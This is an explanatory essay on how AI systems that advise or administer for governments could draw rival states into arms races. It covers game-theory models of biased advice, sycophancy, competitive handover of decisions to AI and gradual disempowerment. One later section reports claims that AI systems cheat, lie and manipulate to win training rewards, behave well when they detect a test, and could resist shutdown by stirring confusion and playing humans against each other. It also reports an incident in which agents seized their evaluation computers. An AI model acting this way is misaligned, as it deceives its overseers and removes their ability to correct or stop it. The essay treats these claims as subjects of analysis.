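# How AI influence over governments could push a society into a competitive trap its own members would not choose

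## What the concern is

Governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to summarise intelligence, draft policy options and run parts of the administration. Many of these are language models, which learn from text and answer questions or carry out tasks in words. Some researchers in AI policy and international relations worry that such systems could help draw states into arms races and similar contests that their own citizens, and often their leaders, would rather avoid. This concern builds on an older problem of rivalry between states, which can arise without computers.

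### Two versions of a race

In a simple example, two rival states, North and South, are each building an AI system that would give its owner a large military and economic lead. Each government can build carefully or rush, which means moving money and staff out of safety testing. Finishing first is worth 10 to a country, and finishing second is worth 2, since the loser still gets to use the technology eventually. If both governments go at the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first, but a government that rushes against a careful rival finishes first three times in four. Rushing also endangers everyone (through accidents, misuse, or a war that starts in a panic), so if either side rushes, each country loses 1. Both governments end up rushing, even though citizens in both countries would prefer that both build carefully.

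Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out this structure for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. Their model does not set specific values, so 10, 2 and 1 are only illustrative. Each cell below gives North's average result, then South's.

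| | South is careful | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **North rushes** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If South is careful, North gets 6 by being careful too and 7 by rushing. If South rushes, North gets 3 by being careful and 5 by rushing. So North rushes whatever it expects South to do, and South reasons the same way. They end up with 5 each, though both would get 6 if both were careful. Neither government has miscalculated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

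Rushing alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 per cent. Finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, so the country gains 2 on average by rushing, which is more than the damage of 1. In general, let *A* and *B* be the values of finishing first and second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats a rushing one, and *c* the damage to each side. Rushing against a careful rival benefits a country when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

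Now raise the damage from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| | South is careful | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **North rushes** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If South is careful, North now does better by being careful too, scoring 6 rather than 5. But if South rushes, North still does better by rushing, scoring 3 rather than 1, because in this model a second rush adds no damage to the first. Both being careful and both rushing are therefore stable outcomes, since neither government gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if each stays at his post but go hungry if one runs off after a rabbit.

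In the second table, only fear that South will rush causes the race. North should hold back if it puts the chance that South will hold back above two thirds, so it holds back at 75 per cent and rushes at 60. In the first table, North rushes even when it is certain of South's restraint. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a standard work of political science, argued that the strongest driver of such races is the harm a state suffers if it holds back while the other does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. In the second table, if holding back alone left North with 2 instead of 1, it would need only even odds of South's restraint.

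Both tables describe a single decision, but real rivals face each other repeatedly. Jervis noted that when a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, each side can find lasting restraint worth more than one round of advantage. Abraham and colleagues add that, for AI, the game ends when AGI arrives. In their repeated version, restraint is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful work brings large benefits in the meantime.

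### Which table is the real one

This is central to the debate over AI races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) place the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) in the second table. They start from the assumptions that usually motivate racing, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that if both hold, the race itself threatens survival, through war between great powers or loss of control over the systems, so each side should prefer mutual restraint.

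Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when states would race and when they would pause. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome then depends almost entirely on how bad a catastrophe would be, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, with a winner who takes everything and low uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give racing as the only stable outcome while that multiple is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the second table. Above 8.9, a state does best to pause even if its rival races. When one state is ahead, the formulas can also produce an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

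These figures look more exact than they are. The 15 per cent is a loose reading of surveys of AI researchers, and nobody has measured the cost of a catastrophe that has not happened. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is small at present, though growing as more people take the danger seriously. Governments act on their estimate of that cost, which somebody has to supply.

Leaders can also be wrong about which table describes their rival's preferences. Researchers long used the prisoner's dilemma to model the Cold War nuclear race. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, questioned that model with a survey of the United States Senate and of people standing in for Soviet elites. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) argued that a "perceptual dilemma" fits the race better. In this dilemma, each side most prefers mutual reductions and fears disarming alone, but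 believes that the other side would most like to arm alone. Each side's own preferences match the second table, but it thinks its opponent's match the first. The evidence is indirect, since it includes guesses by Australian and Israeli members of parliament about what American and Soviet leaders wanted, and politicians have reasons to say in a survey that they favor disarmament. Still, it shows how a mistaken belief about a rival could sustain an arms race for decades.

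Something similar may be happening with AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

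### Names for the problem

A *competitive trap* is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all of them end up with an outcome they like less than one they could have reached together. The situation in the first table is always a trap, and the one in the second becomes a trap once each side expects the other to rush.

Another name for it is "Moloch". Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which the ancient god Moloch devours people's minds and lives. Alexander used it for any competition in which those who sacrifice some other value to get ahead prosper, so everyone else must sacrifice it too. They all end up roughly where they stood before, but without the value. His examples include arms races, sweatshops and fish farms that pollute the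 lake they share. He was explicit that Moloch is a metaphor for a system, with no being behind it that intends the result.

In a *security dilemma*, what one state does to feel safer makes others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whether or not Britain meant to. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as aimed at them. Jervis says they were half right but overlooked that their own navy already held German trade and colonies hostage.

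An *arms race* is a competitive trap in which rival states each keep adding weapons or military technology because the other does. By this definition, a build-up against a state that wants conquest is not a trap, because mutual restraint was never possible. Whether competition over AI is an arms race is disputed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars mostly avoid the term for AI as a whole, because AI is a general technology used throughout the economy and not a weapon, but they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that "security dilemma" is a much more accurate term.

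### What a society's members would choose

A race that a society's own members would not choose is one they would reject if they could bind every government at once, including their own. In Jervis's description, each side would give up its power to defect if the others gave up theirs, but will keep it if they do not. A citizen can therefore consistently vote for more weapons and wish that nobody had them. Asking people whether their country should race, given that the rival is racing, does not measure whether they would choose the race if they could stop all sides.

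The comparison gets harder when citizens want their side to win. In the first table, North would most like to rush alone. That preference alone does not remove the trap, because South would never agree to it, and among the rules both could accept, mutual care still beats a mutual rush. But if North could surge so well that it would win nine mutual rushes out of ten, its expected payoff would be 8.2 from the race and 6 from restraint. Its citizens might then knowingly choose the race, and it would no longer be a trap for North. South would be worse off, and so might third countries, which share the danger but have no vote in either country.

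Citizens also disagree with one another, and the tables do not represent this disagreement. Roussel and colleagues concede that they treat nations as single rational actors, when a governing party also competes to win the next election and may make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. Jervis mentions pressure from a military-industrial complex that values arms for their own sake. A government that races for such reasons is failing its citizens, but an agreement with the rival would not be enough to fix the problem. Opinion surveys can help distinguish these cases if they include questions about mutual restraint as well as about the rival.

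### AI that advises, administers or rules

How much this has to do with AI depends on how far a system's influence reaches. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps gauge that reach. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one.

An AI system *advises* when it gives people analysis or recommendations but they set the goals and choose the means, as when a language model ranks a minister's options before a summit. It *administers* when people set the goals and it chooses the means case by case, as when software assigns interceptors to incoming missiles under rules that officers wrote. It *rules* when it also sets the goals, or when officials can no longer change them.

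The line between advice and delegation is blurry. *Delegation* means letting an AI system take a decision, or prepare it so fully that human approval changes little, so an AI adviser can end up deciding without any change in its legal position. Rendall and colleagues grant that delegation could make decisions more rational, and that AI might be less prone to the emotions that distort human judgement in a crisis. They also list risks: systems that miss what people grasp intuitively, inherited human biases, manipulation by an adversary, and leaders who rely on AI because they do not see these limits.

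*Capture* means that a government's decisions follow the leanings of its AI systems, or of those who control them, rather than the wishes of the society's members. It can happen at any of the three degrees. A cabinet that always takes its AI adviser's top option is captured if the options lean one way, even though humans sign every order.

### Two routes into the trap

One way an adviser can push governments into the trap is by slanting its advice, even without lying or recommending war. In the second table, if North's adviser lowers the estimated chance of South's restraint from 75 per cent to 60, North's best choice changes from care to rushing. If South's adviser slants its advice the same way, both governments rush, and each adviser's pessimistic forecast comes true. An adviser could also overstate the prize for finishing first or understate the shared damage, so that leaders whose situation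 matches the second table believe it matches the first.

Human advisers have done this on their own. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum covered three cases: only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. If both built, according to the memorandum, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but at least it would be no worse off, so the balance favoured building. The memorandum never mentioned the fourth case, mutual restraint, in which neither country built.

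The same sensitivity can also get both sides out of the trap, as when an adviser corrects an estimate from 60 to 75 per cent. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could support cooperation by supplying information and helping to monitor arms control agreements. Formal models of a biased adviser can show only how much a given bias would matter, so we need evidence to learn which way real systems are biased and whether leaders follow their advice.

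The other route is competitive handover, in which rivalry pushes governments to let machines decide. The tables also describe this case if "careful" means keeping a person in the decision and "rushes" means taking the person out. Both governments may prefer a world in which people decide on both sides, but each fears being slower than the other. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all would keep to this, since automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Outside the military, the handover would probably be slower and less dramatic, with people gradually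 losing power as states stopped depending on them.

The routes can reinforce each other. Advice that exaggerates a rival's speed strengthens the case for handing decisions to AI, and a government that has done so has fewer people left who might question the advice.

Neither route requires a conspiracy or a rogue AI. Every official may be loyal, every system may be doing roughly what its makers intended, and there may be no single day on which power changes hands. In a coup, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes, a group conspires to concentrate power in its own hands. In the usual story of an AI takeover, a capable system with its own goals escapes human control and seizes power. Chin and colleagues argue that this story is too narrow, because people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and can do so with systems far below superintelligence. Arresting a conspirator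 or switching off one AI system would not end the race, because the rival would still be there.

In practice the categories can overlap. Whoever controls a government's adviser could deliberately bias its advice, which would bring capture close to a quiet coup. Rendall and colleagues also count loss of control to a superintelligent system among the three main dangers of racing, so a trap that nobody planned could still produce an AI system that plots against people.

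## How a biased adviser can set two governments against each other

The tables for North and South showed what each government stood to gain, but real governments have to guess what their rival wants. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models how an outsider could exploit that uncertainty. The model predates AI advisers, but a small change to it shows how slanted advice to one government can alter the decisions of both.

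### The conflict game

Two governments, A and B, choose at the same time whether to act as a hawk or a dove. Acting as a hawk could mean buying weapons, sending soldiers into disputed territory or starting a war. This has a cost, *c*, which differs between governments and is known only to the government that bears it. If only one government acts as a hawk, it gains *μ* and the other loses *d*. The table gives A's result.

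| | B is a dove | B is a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A is a dove** | 0 | −*d* |
| **A is a hawk** | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

Suppose A thinks B will be a hawk with probability *p*. As a dove, A can expect −*pd*. As a hawk, it pays *c* for certain and gains *μ* with probability 1 − *p*, so it can expect *μ*(1 − *p*) − *c*. Being a hawk is therefore better when

*c* < *μ* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*.

So each government has a cutoff, *x*, and turns hawkish if its cost is below it. Write *F*(*x*) for the chance that a government's cost is below *x*. If both governments use the same cutoff, then *p* equals *F*(*x*), and the cutoff has to satisfy

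*x* = *μ* + (*d* − *μ*)*F*(*x*).

If *d* is larger than *μ*, a more hawkish rival makes being a hawk more attractive, and economists call the actions *strategic complements*. If *d* is smaller than *μ*, a more hawkish rival makes backing down more attractive, as in a game of chicken, and the actions are *strategic substitutes*.

With complements, a government whose cost is below *μ* will be a hawk whatever its rival does, like a player in the prisoner's dilemma. One whose cost is above *d* will always be a dove. A government in between wants to match its rival, like the stag hunters. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's.

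This ignorance starts a chain of fear. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that because a few people enjoy conquest, everyone else has to be aggressive in self-defence. In the model, a government with a cost just above *μ* would be a dove if it were certain that its rival would be one too. But the small chance that the rival is a sure hawk is enough to make the government a hawk as well. The rival can work this out, so governments with slightly higher costs also turn hawkish, and so on up the scale. Reassurance spreads in the other direction, starting with the sure doves, and the two chains meet at the cutoff.

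### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, *μ* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.6. Then a fifth of possible governments are sure hawks and two fifths are sure doves.

If only the sure hawks acted as hawks, the chance of meeting one would be 20 per cent, and any government with a cost below 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 would want to be a hawk as well. That raises the chance to 28 per cent, which raises the cutoff to 0.312. The next round raises the cutoff to about 0.325, and the chance and the cutoff both settle at one third. So each side is hawkish a third of the time, though only a fifth of governments would be hawks regardless. Both stay peaceful 44 per cent of the time (two thirds times two thirds).

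Suppose an adviser persuades A that it would lose 0.8 by being the only dove, when the true loss is still 0.6. If B knows that A believes this, the cutoffs are *x*<sub>A</sub> = 0.2 + 0.6*x*<sub>B</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> = 0.2 + 0.4*x*<sub>A</sub>, which give 0.42 for A and 0.37 for B. The table below compares this with some other cases.

| What the governments believe about *d* | A is a hawk | B is a hawk | Both are doves |
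|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 0.6 | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| A believes 0.8, and B does not know | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| A believes 0.8, and B knows | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| Both believe 0.8, and both know it | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A believes 0.4, and B knows | 26% | 30% | 51% |

B receives sound advice throughout the third row, but it still becomes more hawkish because it correctly expects A to do so. A then has more reason to fear B. Almost half of the fall in the chance of peace, from 40 to 37 per cent, comes from B's reaction and A's response to it.

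Biased advice to A also hurts B, even though B never receives it. For example, a B government with a cost of 0.35 stays a dove when both sides get sound advice, and its expected payoff is −0.20. If A's adviser exaggerates, B does best by turning hawkish, but its expected payoff falls to −0.23. Staying a dove would lower it to −0.25.

When both advisers exaggerate, the chance of peace falls by 19 percentage points, more than twice as much as when only one does. This case may be the more realistic one for AI, because two rival governments would seldom share a human adviser but could easily use the same language model, or two models trained on much the same text.

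The last row shows that the same mechanism can favour peace. If A's adviser plays down the danger of being the only dove, both governments become more peaceful, including the one whose adviser changed nothing. But A then takes a risk it does not understand, since it would still lose 0.6 if it were the only dove.

### Provocateurs and private advisers

In Baliga and Sjöström's own extension of the game, the outsider is a *provocateur* from country A who gives no advice and can only send a public message, such as a speech or a symbolic visit. Everyone knows that the provocateur wants A to be a hawk and B to be a dove. The provocateur also knows A's true cost, which B does not. With strategic complements, the message can cause a conflict, even though it seems that both governments should ignore it.

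Provocation works when A's leader is neither a committed hawk nor a committed dove, but will be peaceful if B is calm and hawkish if B is not. The provocateur speaks up only in that case, because a committed hawk needs no encouragement and a committed dove would not respond. B therefore learns from the provocation that A can be frightened into aggression. Expecting that aggression, B turns hawkish unless it is a committed dove. A anticipates this and turns hawkish too. The provocation gives A no new information and affects A only through the reaction A expects from B.

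Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the second Palestinian uprising. They also discuss the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and President Musharraf moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been pressuring militant groups. By contrast, no terrorist attacks preceded the Pakistani army's own attack at Kargil in 1999, according to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012). In Baliga and Sjöström's interpretation, the agency did not need to provoke India because the army was already going to act.

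B therefore also learns something when a known provocateur stays quiet. A may be a committed hawk, so B becomes warier than it would be without a provocateur. With the numbers from the worked example, the formulas in the 2012 paper imply that a provocation happens about one time in ten and that the chance of peace falls from 44 to 36 per cent. Every kind of government on both sides is worse off, even A's hawks, who agree with the provocateur but would still rather face a dove.

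The two governments could avoid this by both ignoring the provocateur, which is always a stable outcome in the basic model. But as Baliga told Kellogg Insight, "The tricky thing is that both sides have to ignore provocation." That is harder if voters punish leaders who look weak. When a leader gains enough popularity by hitting back, joint restraint is no longer stable, and provocation works whenever A is in the middle.

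With strategic substitutes, the provocateur has no power, because any message that made B more hawkish would make A back down, the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A *pacifist* who wants A to be a dove whatever the consequences can succeed instead, by sending a message that makes B more hawkish and so frightens A into backing down. B gains and A loses, and the message could make peace more or less likely.

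Baliga and Sjöström point out that private messages would be useless to their provocateur, because B has to hear what it says. An AI adviser that speaks only to A's leaders works differently. It has to change what they believe about the payoffs or about B, which it can do only if they trust it. If they knew that it always argued for more weapons, they could discount its advice, and it would lose most of its influence. Exposing a provocateur's bias has no such effect, because that bias is public from the start.

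The two can merge if the advice becomes public. If a newspaper reported that A's AI system had recommended mobilisation, B might react even if both governments thought the system unreliable, and A might then react to B.

Thucydides describes human advisers who depended on trust. In his account of the Peloponnesian War, as Baliga and Sjöström retell it, envoys from Corcyra wanted Athens to help them against Corinth, and they won the argument by saying that war between Athens and Sparta was coming anyway. Corinth's envoys scolded the Spartans for waiting while Athens grew stronger. Corcyra and Corinth each wanted to win a local quarrel, and their forecasts helped persuade Athens and Sparta that the other would fight. The two powers then went to war.

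### Talking directly

Rival governments can talk to each other directly instead of relying on what others tell them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied whether two governments could talk their way out of the chain of fear. Their starting point is much worse than the worked example, because *d* is greater than any government's cost and so no sure doves stop the fear from spreading. Even a tiny share of sure hawks can then make an arms race certain. If costs again run evenly from 0 to 1, with *μ* at 0.01 and *d* at 1.2, only one government in a hundred is a sure hawk. But the share that wants to arm grows from 1 per cent to 2.2, then 3.6, then 5.3, and by the eighteenth step every government wants to arm.

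Before choosing, each government can now announce "hawk" or "dove". The announcements are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. Since every government wants its rival to hold back, one would expect them all to say "dove", which would make the word meaningless.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. Governments with fairly low arming costs, though not the lowest, most want to know what the other side will do so they can match it. They say "hawk", while sure hawks and the most peaceable governments both say "dove". If both governments say "hawk", both hold back, because each knows that a sure hawk would have said "dove". If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceable ones hold back and risk facing a sure hawk. When sure hawks are rare enough, that risk is small and almost every government is peaceable, so the chance of an arms race falls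 from certainty to nearly zero.

A government that acts like a dove may or may not be sincere. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Hitler was insincere when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British one.

The result holds only when sure hawks are very rare, so it does not apply to the worked example, where they make up a fifth of governments. Talk also does not help if the danger comes from a faulty warning system, or if both sides would attack whatever they heard. A biased adviser that exaggerates the prize for getting ahead alone (*μ* here) creates more sure hawks, and with enough of them, announcements can no longer build trust.

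### Why an AI adviser might lean hawkish

An AI system's advice might lean towards aggression for several reasons, most of which are conjectures about how these systems come to be the way they are.

One possible source of bias is the text that language models learn from. Histories, memoirs, news and novels probably give more space to crises that led to war than to those that didn't, and a model trained on them could come to treat escalation as the normal course of events. Official papers may be slanted too, and a model that had learned from documents like the British memorandum on the Seistan railway might also leave mutual restraint off its list of options. But the training text also includes plenty of writing about the horror and waste of war, and developers train their models further to avoid causing harm, which could tilt advice towards caution. Simulated crises are one way to test which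 influence is stronger.

Another bias is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A sycophantic adviser has no fixed lean, so it would strengthen whatever fear or trust a leader already felt. The danger is greatest when leaders on both sides already think the worst of each other, as Plous argued they did in the Cold War, because each leader's adviser would confidently confirm that view.

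Sycophancy may come partly from how companies train their models. In one widely used method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. If raters like to be agreed with, this rewards agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent the method. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, three lectures given in Toronto in November, Christiano (2026) argued that such training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes just makes it cleverer. The lectures were about loss of control, so they only loosely support a worry about flattery in government.

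Companies that sell AI systems have interests too. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that republished the lectures, notes that American defence spending gives the government substantial influence over what AI companies build. A company that earned much of its income from armed forces would benefit when governments felt threatened, so it might be slow to correct a product that exaggerated threats. This motive is far from evidence that any company has slanted its model's advice.

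A foreign power might also tamper with a government's adviser. In the conflict game, every government wants its rival to be a dove, so if B could secretly alter A's adviser, it would usually make the advice more peaceful to leave A unprepared. A third state that hoped to gain from a quarrel between A and B would have more reason to make the advice hawkish, much as Corcyra had with Athens.

The last possibility is that an AI system has its own aims and benefits when people are divided. Christiano raised this in his second lecture, on 10 November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), a Newsweek article, quotes him as saying that an AI system working against a company or government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". He argued that if a government tried to shut the system down, the system could create so much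 confusion that ordinary people would not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies.

Christiano was describing a system that resists being shut down, not one that gives slanted advice to two governments. But such an adviser could also make shutdown harder by feeding distrust between the governments, since governments that distrust each other find it harder to agree on switching something off. Christiano considers it especially dangerous if the United States concludes that further development is unsafe only after an adversary has the technology, because it would then have to carry on regardless or stop alone.

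A system that gained from the conflict itself would want both sides to be hawks and would have no reason to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur, by contrast, wants B to stay calm and so provokes only when it will change what A does. If everyone knew the system's aims, its public messages would carry no information, because it would send the same ones whatever the facts. To influence either government, it would have to hide those aims and rely on trust.

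Christiano's main example of AI systems working against their overseers is an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. The incident is evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, but not that they can turn governments against each other. Christiano himself says the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control within three years, but says that any figure is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. It also relays a remark by the technology site Gizmodo that urgency helps some AI safety organisations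 to raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

The causes of an adviser's bias differ in how they can be detected. Tests on invented crises should reveal a bias from training text. Testers can detect sycophancy only by varying what the user seems to believe. A system that hides its aims might behave well whenever it detects a test, and Christiano says that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

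### What the model assumes and leaves out

Much depends on whether real rivalries involve complements or substitutes. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) modeled two states bargaining over territory. They found complements when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes when conflict is very destructive. The latter fits the common view of the Cold War as a series of games of chicken, and suggests that a provocateur might have little power between nuclear states. But they also found that even very destructive conflicts can involve complements if states fear a surprise attack that leads automatically to war. Evidence from actual conflicts is mixed. The 2012 paper cites research finding that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly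 deterred it.

A trusted private adviser can do damage in either case, though the rival's reaction differs. If the values in the worked example are swapped, so that *μ* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, each side is hawkish 43 per cent of the time. If A's adviser then persuades A that *d* is 0.4, and B knows this, A becomes hawkish 52 per cent of the time and B 39 per cent. B's reaction made the conflict worse with the original values, but here it dampens it. A also gains from its mistake because B becomes less hawkish, so A may never find out that the advice was wrong.

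The worked example also requires A to be oddly stubborn. B knows that A has the wrong figure for *d*, and A knows how B will act, yet A never considers that B might be right. A real government might ask why its rival, or its own allies, saw things so differently. But governments have to rely on someone's estimate of *d*, just as they do for the damage an AI catastrophe would cause.

In the basic game, each government chooses once between two options and cannot revise its choice. The game treats buying a missile and firing one as the same kind of act, so it cannot represent *deterrence*, in which weapons prevent a war by making the consequences of starting one too severe. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they assume mutual distrust causes the conflict, and that their model cannot settle whether it does. The model also assumes that governments follow the chain of fear to its end, but real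 leaders might stop after a step or two. This is one reason to test such games on people in a laboratory.

The basic game also has no citizens. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström describe an extension in which leaders need public support and the typical citizen, like the governments in the middle, wants to match whatever the rival does. Two full democracies are more peaceful towards each other than two dictatorships, because voters punish a leader who attacks a peaceful neighbour. But a democracy reacts more aggressively than a dictatorship to a growing threat, because voters also punish a leader who fails to respond. The most warlike governments are those that lose power only if they stay peaceful when the rival attacks, for example because a hawkish minority is large enough to keep them in office otherwise. An AI system that frightened the public could therefore push an elected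 government towards conflict even if its ministers ignored the system's advice.

Finally, accurate advice would not always solve the problem, as a counterexample in the same article shows. A large state is deciding whether to attack a small state that may have weapons of mass destruction. A greedy large state will attack only if the small state is probably unarmed, while a fearful one will attack only if the small state is probably armed. A small state that cannot tell which kind it faces may do best to keep secret whether it is armed, as Saddam Hussein did, leaving enough doubt to deter a greedy state without alarming a fearful one. In some versions of this game, secrecy prevents any attack. If a new technology then reveals the truth, the large state attacks in some cases where it would have held back. An AI adviser that was good at finding hidden weapons could have the same effect even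 if it were unbiased.

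## Why governments might hand decisions to AI and lose the power to take them back

In the conflict game, the damage came from biased advice. But a government could also lose control of its decisions when its advisers are accurate and every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small steps that each look sensible. In their account, humans slowly lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces the people these systems depend on.

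### What governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments serve their citizens partly because they cannot function without them, and that this may matter more than elections, the most visible reason. Citizens pay taxes, serve in the army, staff government offices and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist they cite, argued that this dependence did much to make states responsive to their citizens. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

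AI could replace each of these contributions. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, governments would rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to keep people educated and productive. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police officers, so governments would have less to fear from antagonising their families and neighbours. Software could apply rules without the discretion that officials use when a rule makes no sense. And a state that used AI to predict protests and break them up early would depend less on willing cooperation.

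Most of this has not happened yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for human labour has made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. Their argument depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role.

Rivalry between states creates much of the pressure to hand decisions to AI. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that gives more of this work to AI, so each has a reason to hand it over early. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in a 2024 article that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

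AI could also appeal to governments that have no rivals. It could cost less than a civil service, and obedient software does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A dictator might automate the police to protect himself from his own subjects. That would be a disaster for them, but it would not be a competitive trap, because the dictator would be getting what he wanted.

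Replacing people also weakens those who might object. A strike by border guards has little force if the border runs without them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation starts to look like a bottleneck, and institutions cut it for ordinary efficiency reasons. Skills may disappear even earlier. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in training for work they think AI will soon do. Checking an AI system's decisions may then require AI.

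Generous policies could have the same effect. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which life might look good, with less crime, better services and continuing elections. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, so voting changes little. In their extreme outcome, the state treats people as a threat or a nuisance. It is less clear how the first outcome would lead to the second. A state that no longer needs its citizens has lost one reason to treat them well, but its leaders may have others, such as habit, law and conscience.

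### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live mostly on money that their citizens did not earn. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the term *rentier state* to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from foreign payments, typically for oil, and its oil industry has few links to the rest of the economy. Mahdavy observed that such a government can grow without taxing its people, which leaves it freer to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation". Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by AI profits.

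There is good evidence for this in dictatorships. Ross (2015) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong support for the claim that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil has a negative effect on democracy.

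Some of the research tests the tax mechanism directly. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on government finances and found that the political effect comes from the revenue governments receive, not from the country's resource income. This is close to the evidence Kulveit and colleagues need, since their argument is also about where a government's money comes from.

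Other researchers dispute that oil is to blame. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), argued that lasting differences between countries, which earlier studies had not accounted for, could explain the pattern. Using data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only around 1980, after oil-producing countries had nationalised their industries and taken the profits that foreign companies used to keep. According to Ross, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to.

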